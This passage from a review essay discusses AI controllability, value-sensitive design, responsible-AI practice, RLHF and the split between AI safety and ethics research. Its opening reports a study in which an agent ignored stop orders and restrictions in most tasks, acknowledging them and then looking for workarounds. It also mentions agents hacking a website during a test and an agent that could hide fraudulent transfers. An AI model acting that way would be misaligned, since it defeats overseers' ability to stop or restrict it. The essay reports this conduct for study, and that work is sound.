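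Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, use "controllability" to mean something closer to obedience. They call an AI system controllable if people can reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict it while it is running, and if it remains useful when nobody intervenes. They argue that alignment does not ensure this, because a model that usually behaves well may still ignore an order to stop.

To test the idea, the researchers wrote 900 tasks that combine a dangerous goal with a restriction or an order to stop. An agent called OpenClaw, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, continued towards the forbidden goal in 63 per cent of them. Two sets of publicly available safety add-ons reduced this only to 58 and 59 per cent. When the forbidden goal was to gather information about internal systems, the agent continued about nine times in ten, with or without the add-ons. It often acknowledged the restriction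 and then looked for another way to reach the goal.

The results show that instructions and add-ons restrained this agent poorly. They do not rule out that an operator could have stopped it by shutting down the program or withdrawing its passwords. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of enforcement, outside the model's own reasoning, but they have not built or tested the complete system they describe. Many of their tasks began as attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, so the test partly measures resistance to misuse. To those who expect better alignment to solve the problem, they reply that people need a way to intervene when alignment fails.

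AI control tries to limit the harm from models that may have bad aims, which requires more than obedience. A bank's payments agent might be controllable in Li and colleagues' sense, because it stops whenever an employee tells it to, but still steal money if it can hide the transfers. Wiener warned that being able to intervene is of little use to people who cannot tell that something is wrong.

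## What do value-sensitive design and responsible AI ask for?

A control theorist can keep a system out of dangerous states only after somebody has decided which states are dangerous. This is easy for a braking car. For a robot that helps an 84-year-old woman at home, the dangerous states might include a fall that nobody notices, but also her son learning from the robot which friends have visited her. Value-sensitive design is a method for finding such concerns early and building the product around them.

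### How value-sensitive design works

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea, but the method concentrates on values of moral importance, such as privacy, fairness and autonomy.

Value-sensitive design divides the work into three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers ask whom the product will affect, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys or experiments. In a technical investigation, they examine how a technology helps or hinders a value, or build something that supports the value better. Designers go back and forth between the three because a result in one can change the others.

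One early project concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The team used the ethical rules for research on human subjects to work out what informed consent requires online. A website has to tell people about the likely benefits and harms, and people have to understand this, be free from pressure, be capable of deciding and have a clear chance to refuse. By these standards, the browsers Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer improved between 1995 and 1999, but by default they still accepted every cookie without telling the user.

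The team therefore redesigned the Mozilla browser to list each cookie in a sidebar as a website set it, with third-party cookies in red. After trials, the team added another condition, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests may stop reading them and agree out of habit, as when they click "accept all" to get rid of a cookie banner.

Friedman and colleagues also distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who feel its effects without using it. Designers often forget the second group. In one project, researchers studied whether a large screen with a live view of a nearby plaza could do office workers as much good as a window. The workers were the direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza, who did not know that a camera was showing them to an office, were the indirect ones. The researchers therefore surveyed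 750 people in the plaza and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about the invasion of privacy, which an experiment on the office workers alone would have missed.

Nearly everyone could be an indirect stakeholder in some product. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people the product affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. Designers can manage that for one plaza, but it is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which affects almost every kind of person in some way.

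Interviews can be simple. An older person may object to video monitoring at home. If the interviewer asks why, she might answer that she is happy for her family to know she has company, but not who it is. If the interviewer asks why again, she might say that she has a new friend and considers this none of their business. The designers now know that a system may report that she has a visitor, but must not identify the person.

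The method has spread well beyond browsers. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) mentions implantable medical devices and information systems for transitional justice, the effort to deal with a country's past atrocities.

### From a value to a design requirement

The instruction to "respect privacy" is too vague for a programmer to implement directly. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes a hierarchy that makes such instructions usable. Designers translate a value into norms, which specify what respecting it means in a particular setting, and then translate each norm into requirements that somebody can build. They can also work upwards from a requirement by asking what it is for, which may uncover values that nobody had stated.

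The designers first have to decide what they mean by privacy. Van de Poel describes three common ideas of it and applies them to a health app, but each would also lead to a different care robot. If privacy means secrecy, the robot should collect as little data as possible and delete it soon. If it means control, the woman needs to be able to choose who receives which data, and to change her mind. On the third view, information should go only where people would find it appropriate. For example, most people would tell their doctor about an illness but not their employer. The designers then have to find out such customs beforehand and build them into the robot.

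Suppose the designers choose control. Part of their hierarchy might look like this:

| Value | Norm | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The woman decides who learns what about her life at home | A screen shows who receives which information; she can withdraw permission by voice; reports to her family leave out visitors' names |
| Safety | Somebody comes quickly if she falls and cannot get up | The robot detects a fall in any room; it alerts a contact if she is still on the floor after five minutes |

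Most of these requirements are compatible, but some conflict in the bathroom, where she could easily slip and will not allow a camera.

One way to settle it is to put both values on the same scale. Suppose the designers give a bathroom camera 9 out of 10 for safety and 2 for privacy, and a pressure-sensitive floor 7 for safety and 8 for privacy. If safety has weight *w* and privacy has weight 1 − *w*, the camera wins when

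9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 7*w* + 8(1 − *w*),

which is true when *w* is greater than 0.75. A son who gives safety a weight of 0.8 would choose the camera, whereas his mother, who gives it 0.6, would choose the floor. The arithmetic shows where they disagree, but not whose weight to use.

Van de Poel lists three alternatives. First, designers can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets both minimums, much as Bajcsy and Fisac treat people's needs as constraints. Second, they can reinterpret a value. If the woman objects to people seeing her, rather than to the camera itself, the robot could analyse the pictures and delete them immediately. Third, they can look for a new design that removes the conflict. The floor nearly does this because it takes no pictures, but it might mistake a dropped laundry basket for a fall.

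The son and his mother may also disagree about the same requirement. He wants an alert after every fall, and she wants none. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may just reflect who has more power, which could be the son if he is paying for the robot. More hopefully, Van de Poel adds that people can agree on a requirement for different reasons. The mother might accept the five-minute delay because it usually gives her time to get up by herself, and the son might accept it because it limits how long she could lie there.

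Umbrello et al., in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (2021), apply the hierarchy to PHAROS 2.0, a robot that demonstrates exercises to older people at home and assesses how they do them. They derive a norm about privacy and consent from the value of autonomy, then use that norm to derive a requirement for short, clear spoken requests for consent. Another norm under autonomy is that the robot should adapt its behaviour to the person in front of it, so they require it to recognise automatically whether that person is a patient or a member of the medical staff. But automatic recognition may also reduce people's privacy, so two requirements that serve the same value can conflict.

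Engineers can use the results in a hazard analysis. Rismani and colleagues count a violated value as a loss in STPA, so an analyst could begin with a breach of privacy, such as a leaked list of visitors, as well as with an injury, such as a broken hip.

### Safety as one item on a list

Trustworthy AI begins with a ready-made list of values. In 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which derive seven requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The EU's AI Act later incorporated some of the group's ideas. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

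| EU expert group's requirement | Nearest NIST characteristics | A question about the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No separate item | Can she switch it off? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Does it still call for help if the internet fails? |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Who can see its pictures? |
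| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Can she find out why it rang her son? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does it understand her accent? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item | Will her carers visit less often? |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Who pays if it misses a fall? |

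NIST defines a safe system as one that, under defined conditions, does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. An engineer would recognise this definition but would also treat reliability and human oversight as part of the case for safety, whereas the lists make them separate items. In practice the items overlap. For example, a robot's failure to understand a Glaswegian woman calling for help is both unfair and unsafe.

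Neither list ranks its items. NIST warns that accurate but opaque systems and secure but unfair ones are undesirable, but leaves organisations to decide how to balance these qualities. The EU group wants developers to justify and record their trade-offs, and not to proceed with a design if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. *Unsafe at any AUC* observes that NIST's framework has quickly become the main reference for industry and government, but is so flexible that each organisation must work out for itself what to do.

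### What responsible AI teams do, and whether it helps

Suppose a council wants a model to suggest which families a social worker should visit first. A responsible AI team might begin with an impact assessment, asking who the system could harm and how a family could challenge a mistake. The team would document where the training data came from, what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. Later it might audit the model, for instance by comparing how often the model wrongly flags families from different backgrounds.

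There is little evidence about how much of this work prevents harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that researchers have proposed many documentation formats but seldom studied whether these formats communicate risk better. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards (standard descriptions of AI models) on the website Hugging Face. Developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation much less often than the section on training, although a user worried about harm would probably need those two sections most.

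Public audits have a better record. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program was wrong about roughly 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, tested newer versions and found that all three companies had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. This suggests that the publicity helped, though two companies make a small comparison group. The audits also measured only accuracy, and more accurate facial recognition is not always safer.

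Audits achieve less when companies can decide whether to publish them. New York City requires employers to publish an audit of some kinds of hiring software, but employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers their software. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched for these audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. Because of this discretion, outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers broke the law.

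Companies also consult people whom their products affect. *Unsafe at any AUC* summarises a study of this practice in the American AI industry by Kallina and colleagues (2025). Companies mostly looked for commercially useful opinions, usually asked late in development, and rarely included people who did not use the product, the indirect stakeholders whom value-sensitive design is supposed to protect.

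Wikipedia did better with ORES, a machine-learning project whose developers let volunteers report problems, test early versions, adjust the settings and relabel the training data. This resolved many errors and biases. The volunteers could change the system, whereas a company that holds a consultation can ignore the views it collects.

### Human values in the training of a model

AI safety researchers also talk about human values, but alignment research often starts with a target that somebody has already chosen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question, and a separate model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a reward *r*, and usually assumes that

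P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

This method can turn a small majority into near unanimity. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer blunt advice and 40 prefer gentle advice. To match these figures, the blunt answer's reward must exceed the gentle answer's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Developers usually also apply a penalty, of strength β, if the chatbot moves too far from its earlier behaviour. Ideal training then multiplies the ratio of blunt to gentle answers by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, a chatbot that used to give both equally often would now give the blunt answer about 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 of the 100 raters preferred the gentle one.

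It therefore matters who the raters are. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors, and acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that their model had learned the preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than those of humanity. People outside the conversation may have no say. If a landlord asks a chatbot for a frightening letter to a tenant, a rater may judge how well the letter serves the landlord, but nobody consults the tenant.

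Written principles make the choice of values easier to see. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. An AI system then does much of the comparing of answers that people did before. Somebody still has to write the list, but outsiders can read and criticise it if the company publishes it.

Value-sensitive design is mainly about who should choose the target and how, whereas these training methods are about making a model follow it. Either can succeed without the other. A housing association might spend a year agreeing with its tenants on how a chatbot should treat them, then find that the model breaks one rule in ten, while a company might get its chatbot to keep every rule without speaking to any tenants.

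Some projects try to do both. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's list. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

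OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) applied a similar approach to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers and compared their judgements with the rules. The two mostly agreed, and where they differed, the company changed some rules and kept others. Both projects gave the public more influence than a team of contractors would have had, but the companies decided what to do with the results. A sample of 1,000 may also include very few people from a small minority. Google DeepMind did at least seek out such people for its focus groups with marginalised communities.

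### Looking beyond the model

In 2023 most safety tests for generative AI consisted of giving a model prompts and marking its answers. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a wider approach that year in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They divided evaluation into three layers, using misinformation as an example. In the capability layer, testers measure how often a model produces false statements. In the human interaction layer, they find out whether people believe those statements. In the systemic layer, they study how widespread use of the model affects society, for instance whether trust in public information declines.

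They reviewed the existing tests and found that most belonged to the capability layer. They also suggested that developers are best placed to test capabilities, while companies that build applications can study users, and governments and other outside bodies can investigate wider effects. Tests of the model alone cannot do the last two kinds of work.

*Unsafe at any AUC* looks further into the organisations that build and use AI. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the title of Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, such as harmful and harmless messages. The paper argues that responsible AI has repeated six mistakes familiar from engineering disasters.

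Organisations perceive risks poorly. For example, the developers of an American healthcare model had been worried about bias, but they used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Black patients had spent less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Organisations also reward growth over safety and are always in a rush. The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and later lost the submarine. Organisations also suppress bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could endanger the bank, and the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

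The fifth mistake is to assume that safe components make a safe system, an assumption Leveson has long criticized. The last is to pass responsibility down to whoever is using the machine. If a medical chatbot recommends two drugs that patients should not take together, the hospital may blame the nurse whose job was to catch its errors, even if she had little information about where it was likely to fail.

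The paper describes the limits of two remedies, official critics and documentation. An official critic may help a team notice dangers, but in experiments, people who merely played devil's advocate had limited effects. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. Documentation is useful for tracing who decided what and why, but there can be so much of it that nobody finds the problem.

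A more promising example comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. They agree with managers on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service should be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the team has used up the budget, it can delay new features without having to argue its case from scratch. A responsible AI team could similarly agree in advance which audit result would stop a release. But a company loses money when its website fails, whereas a biased model may mainly harm other people. The paper therefore predicts that companies will sometimes need regulation or outside pressure before they make such a commitment.

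The six lessons are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from organisations that had disasters. Many companies hurry and discourage bad news without having a disaster, so we cannot tell from these cases how much each habit adds to the risk. The paper acknowledges that researchers still have to test which governance practices work for AI. It also does not settle whether describing social harms in the terms of safety engineering would lose some of what activists and affected people mean by them.

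### Can a method show which values are right?

Critics often complain that lists of principles help least when the principles conflict. For example, both "respect privacy" and "prevent harm" apply to the bathroom camera. Defenders reply that a list can still stop designers from overlooking a value, and that recording a trade-off lets other people challenge it. Safety engineers also make value judgements when they decide how much risk is acceptable.

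Principles are also hard to test. Van de Poel writes that no good methods exist for showing that a design embodies the values its designers intended. He also knows of few good examples in which a team considered several values throughout a design process and the result was then systematically evaluated. Designers can test the requirements at the bottom of the hierarchy, such as whether the robot raises the alarm after five minutes. Passing that test shows that they built what they specified, but the woman might still feel watched.

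They may find this out only once people use the product. Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, bothered bystanders even when it was not recording, which showed that privacy could involve more than controlling information. Van de Poel therefore recommends monitoring a product after release and revising the design when its effects or people's values change. Critics add that users, not designers, decide which values a technology serves. He replies that design still matters because it makes some uses easier than others, but he accepts that a technical solution can distract people from the real problem.

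Published principles can also serve as advertising. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the EU expert group, called its guidelines "ethics washing" in 2019. He had helped draft a list of uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including lethal autonomous weapons, but the final text listed them only as critical concerns. He still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere. Companies can follow such a document superficially, as they can a safety case, but a public commitment gives employees and journalists a standard to hold them to.

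The most serious objection is that value-sensitive design does not say which values are right. Van de Poel notes that some critics think the method lacks a moral basis, while others think it relies too much on universal values. Friedman and colleagues do claim that people everywhere hold certain values but express them differently. For example, Inuit families in igloos have customs that protect some privacy without separate rooms. But people who agree that privacy matters can still disagree about whether a son may know when his mother falls.

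Designers also cannot simply adopt whatever stakeholders want. Some people think it important to treat members of another race differently, but Van de Poel says this does not make discrimination morally valuable. He wants designers and stakeholders to examine together whether there are good reasons for each value. He does not think the method should be based on one moral theory, because people disagree about moral theories too. This reply is reasonable, but it means two careful teams could follow the method and build different robots.

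The developers of UrbanSim, a program that predicts how a city will grow, found a partial answer. They committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy. They treated other values, such as affordable housing or room for business to expand, as the views of particular groups, and let each group check the predictions that mattered to it. This affected the programming, because some residents cared about being able to walk to places, and simulating walking required a finer map than simulating driving. Residents who disagreed about what their city should become could use the same program, although its developers had chosen the first three values themselves.

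## How separate are the communities in practice?

A researcher who measures racial bias in a chatbot and one who tests whether it would deceive its developers may work in the same building and never write a paper together. Several studies have tried to find out how common this is, mostly by comparing AI safety with AI ethics, which overlaps heavily with responsible AI. There is much less evidence on how separate either field is from safety engineering or control theory.

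### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four conferences covered AI in general, five covered language processing, and three specialised in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy machine learning.

A program first searched these papers for 114 keywords typical of AI safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of AI ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on 225 papers, this search returned far too many irrelevant ones. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

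The keywords also determined which camp a paper belonged to. Its score was

safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords).

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics keywords that were safety keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. They called a paper "pure safety" if it scored 1, "pure ethics" if it scored 0 and "mixed" if it scored anything in between. They scored authors in the same way from all their papers, then mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 authors who had at least two.

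Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same camp, safety or ethics. They also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written with the next. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. (According to the paper's abstract, 5 per cent of papers provide over 85 per cent of the bridges, but the detailed results are about authors.) Removing the 100 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within a camp to 85.8 per cent, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7 per cent.

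### How much do these figures prove?

The mixed authors are a problem for the 83.1 per cent figure because they make up 51 per cent of everyone on the map. By definition, a pure safety author has never written a paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has never written one with a safety keyword. The two therefore cannot have written a paper together, and every collaboration between the camps must include a mixed author.

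Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these people, but their other percentages give a clue. They report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 0.831.

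This matches the overall figure exactly, as it would if there were only two groups. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably assigned each mixed author to one group or the other. If so, many of the people they describe as working only on safety or only on ethics had published on both.

The labels also depend partly on the collaborations themselves. Two colleagues who write a paper about tricking chatbots both get its safety keywords, which makes their labels more alike. Some separation is probably still real, since 83.1 per cent of collaborations are within a camp, and only about half would be if people in two camps of this size chose partners at random. But the real separation is probably smaller than the 83.1 per cent suggests.

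The finding about bridges is weaker. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random among the authors and repeated the calculation. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were still on 86.4 per cent of the chains, compared with 88.1 per cent with the real labels. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific people write with many others, as is common in science.

The distances between researchers are also hard to interpret. Within five steps, chains of co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, fewer than the 21.5 per cent expected with shuffled labels. But they connected only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers may be scattered as well as cut off from safety researchers.

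The keywords are debatable too. "Explainability" counts towards safety and "transparency" towards ethics, though a study of why a bank's model refused someone a loan could use either word. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that defining the fields differently could change the numbers. They also left out journals and preprints, and they point out that researchers can influence each other without writing papers together.

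None of the twelve conferences is about safety engineering or control theory. The language model also had instructions to reject papers that merely applied AI to another field, so it would probably have rejected a paper on assuring a railway's signalling software even if one of the conferences had published it. The study therefore measures only the gap between AI ethics and AI safety.

### Do the papers discuss each other's concerns?

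*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. It covered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from 35 research groups and individuals. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

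By these scores, 95.4 per cent of the papers were "disengaged". Another 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to build common ground, and 32 mainly tried to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational, and safety papers were more likely to be in either of the two friendlier groups.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields. But any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, so the scoring cannot detect a refusal. Researchers testing whether a skin cancer detector works on dark skin have no particular reason to discuss models that deceive their developers. The 95.4 per cent figure shows that papers seldom discuss the other field, but not that researchers are hostile to it. The study also found shared concerns, including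 opaque models, results that nobody can reproduce and weak governance.

People have not always treated AI ethics as separate from AI safety. *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative survey of the field, counted AI ethics as one of three parts of AI safety, alongside technical research and policy.

A comparable count of collaborations with safety engineers or control theorists is hard to find, and the nearest evidence is about research topics. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and with a word for a stage of a system's life, such as design or training. They added papers found through the references of eleven influential works, read the candidates and kept 383.

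Much of this research was ordinary engineering. Noise and unusual data, such as mislabelled pictures that confuse a classifier, made up 23 per cent of the risks recorded. Undesirable behaviour, the category that included the few papers on existential risk, made up 4 per cent. Three in ten papers developed an algorithm and tried it out, while fewer than one in fifty tested a system in the real world. One group of papers, on agents that learn by trial and error, dealt with stability and staying within limits, as control theorists do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology.

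The search made this result more likely. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and many people who use it would not call themselves AI safety researchers. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where much alignment research first appears. It excluded papers that were useful for only one application, although safety engineers usually work on particular applications. The review shows that many AI researchers work on problems a safety engineer would recognise, but they may never have read any safety engineering.

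### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Timnit Gebru and other critics from AI ethics argue that work on a speculative and unlikely catastrophe takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. Those people have to wait longer for justice as a result. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, similarly argues that the fear of superintelligence relies on doubtful assumptions, while researchers have thoroughly documented present harms and rights violations. Families wrongly accused in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, could show a court their debts.

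People who worry about extinction can reply that nobody would be left to document it, so waiting for similar evidence would mean never acting. They can also question whether one concern takes attention from the other.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic risks draw attention away from immediate harms. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophic risks increased participants' concern about those risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which remained greater.

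This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence against competition for money, because a foundation cannot spend the same million pounds on both a bias audit and a study of deceptive models. To settle the funding question, researchers would have to find out whether new funding for extinction research came from budgets that would otherwise have paid for work on present harms.

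Critics also complain that AI ethics recommendations can be too vague to act on, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. A programmer told to make a model "more inclusive" may not know what to change. This criticism is fair for some recommendations but not for the whole field. When Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates for darker-skinned women, the companies knew which figure they had to improve.

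### Does a broad meaning weaken "safety"?

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wants work on extinction to have its own name. Some members of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of that work, worry more about what companies call safety. In the discussion of *Beware safety washing*, a post on the movement's forum, one commenter thought that researchers who make AI products safer could honestly call their work "AI safety" but might be accused of safetywashing. The commenter preferred "existential safety" for work on extinction. Fair Trade also came up as a comparison, since the involvement of large companies there seems to have lowered standards and encouraged many weak certificates.

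Habli and McDermid (2024) asked in *AI safety*, a short article for a newsletter on safety-critical systems, whether safety engineers could realistically take on AI's less tangible moral, social and economic harms. Engineers have well-tested ways to estimate how often a train's brakes will fail, but no comparable way to estimate how much a chatbot will damage trust in elections.

A narrow meaning of AI safety also has drawbacks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued in 2025 that if people equate AI safety with preventing extinction, the field may put off researchers with other concerns. Members of the public may not realise that it deals with everyday failures, and people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Policy warned in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*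 (2025) that narrowing the focus could be dangerous.

### Did AI companies take over the engineers' words?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the respected words of safety engineering while replacing its methods. Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that often criticises the AI industry.

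Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate a danger and society should decide how much of it is acceptable. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West object that no democratic body has set such a limit for AI, and that AI companies have set their own instead.

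They give several examples of words that changed meaning on the way:

| Term | Meaning in established engineering or security practice | Meaning they find among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, property or the environment more than is tolerable | Making a model follow people's aims, or limiting the spread of dangerous abilities |
| Safety case | An argument that a system meets a limit already set | A basis for setting the target, or support for a vague claim such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe" |
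| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds | Trying to make a model produce harmful answers |

The strictest of the engineers' Safety Integrity Levels allows a safeguard to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A promise not to cause a catastrophe includes no such number and doesn't define "catastrophe".

Khlaaf and Myers West worry especially that a military official who sees that a targeting system has a "safety case" may assume it meets military standards, and approve a system that would fail them. They also think the new meaning makes safety easier to dismiss. Safety engineering helps make power plants reliable, yet the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the future of AI would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

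The York researchers who study safety cases share several of these complaints, but they treat the problems as mistakes that AI researchers can correct. Khlaaf and Myers West also accept that systematic safety thinking could improve tests of a model's abilities. They have strong evidence that the words have changed but weaker evidence of why, since people who borrow a method from another field often misunderstand it without meaning to lower standards.

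Their account of AI safety is also too uniform. They say its supporters use an arms race with China and the fear of extinction to speed up the military use of AI. That may describe some companies and their allies, but many people in the field want AI development to slow down. Roytburg and Miller mention broad support in both AI safety and AI ethics for the 2023 call to pause research. Worries about autonomous models have also become harder to describe as speculative since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

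A company could add that it needs some threshold until parliaments choose one. This explains why companies set thresholds, but Starr's objection still applies. He wanted to separate the job of deciding how much danger the public should accept from the job of judging whether a product is below that level, and the company would be doing both for its own product.

### How the gap looks from inside

The communities are separate partly because people don't know each other's subject. In August 2024 a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list complained, in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, about colleagues who were helping to write AI standards. He said that perhaps one or two of those he knew had any experience of AI before they started. He compared these colleagues to people who explain how to build a compiler, which translates code for a computer, without knowing how to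 analyse a programming language.

A systems safety engineer who also campaigns about existential risk gave a similar account of both sides in 2026. In this account, many safety engineers either assume that their existing methods will work on AI unchanged or refuse to believe that AI is dangerous at all. Many AI safety researchers rightly doubt that the methods will transfer so easily, but then ignore everything else engineers know about managing dangerous technology. The AI organisations the engineer had spoken to remained very sceptical that systems safety had much to offer them.

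The engineer thought that engineers and AI safety researchers often meet the same failure under different names. Engineers who write requirements for a delivery robot learn to assume that it will take every instruction literally, and they look for the stupidest or least convenient ways it could comply. AI safety researchers do much the same when they look for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose.

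Where people work also affects how separate the communities are. *The factory gate fallacy*, an essay on an AI safety forum, criticises the belief that people who know how to make AI safe should mostly work at the few companies that build frontier models. That belief gives little role to engineers at hospitals or ports, who see what happens when somebody connects a model to real equipment.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than those who studied governance or the social side of AI. Most participants came through a conference meant to unite the fields, so the average technical researcher may collaborate even less often.

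The interviews suggest some reasons, even among researchers who already thought the other field's questions mattered. One researcher estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to AI. A doctoral student whose supervisor wanted only better benchmark scores planned to include social questions in a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies of people because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as women's work.

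### What came of the attempts at bridging?

Engineers have begun to speak at AI safety events. In November 2024 the British institute held a conference in Berkeley on companies' safety frameworks. There, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explained in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* how engineers assure critical systems such as aircraft flight controls, and what AI developers might learn from them. At the Technical AI Safety Conference in 2026, a speaker from the AI safety field presented similar ideas, arguing that a disaster never has a single root cause. The talk was later published as *Engineering a safer world*. Such talks spread ideas, but developers who like them may still test only the model.

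Doctoral centres could have a more lasting effect, because their students learn the methods before they join one of the communities. King's College London and Imperial College have run one on safe and trusted AI since 2019. In 2024 York opened another, SAINTS, on the safety of autonomous systems that use AI. Students there work alongside people from fields such as law and philosophy. Its first students are still completing their doctorates, so it is too early to know where they will work or with whom.

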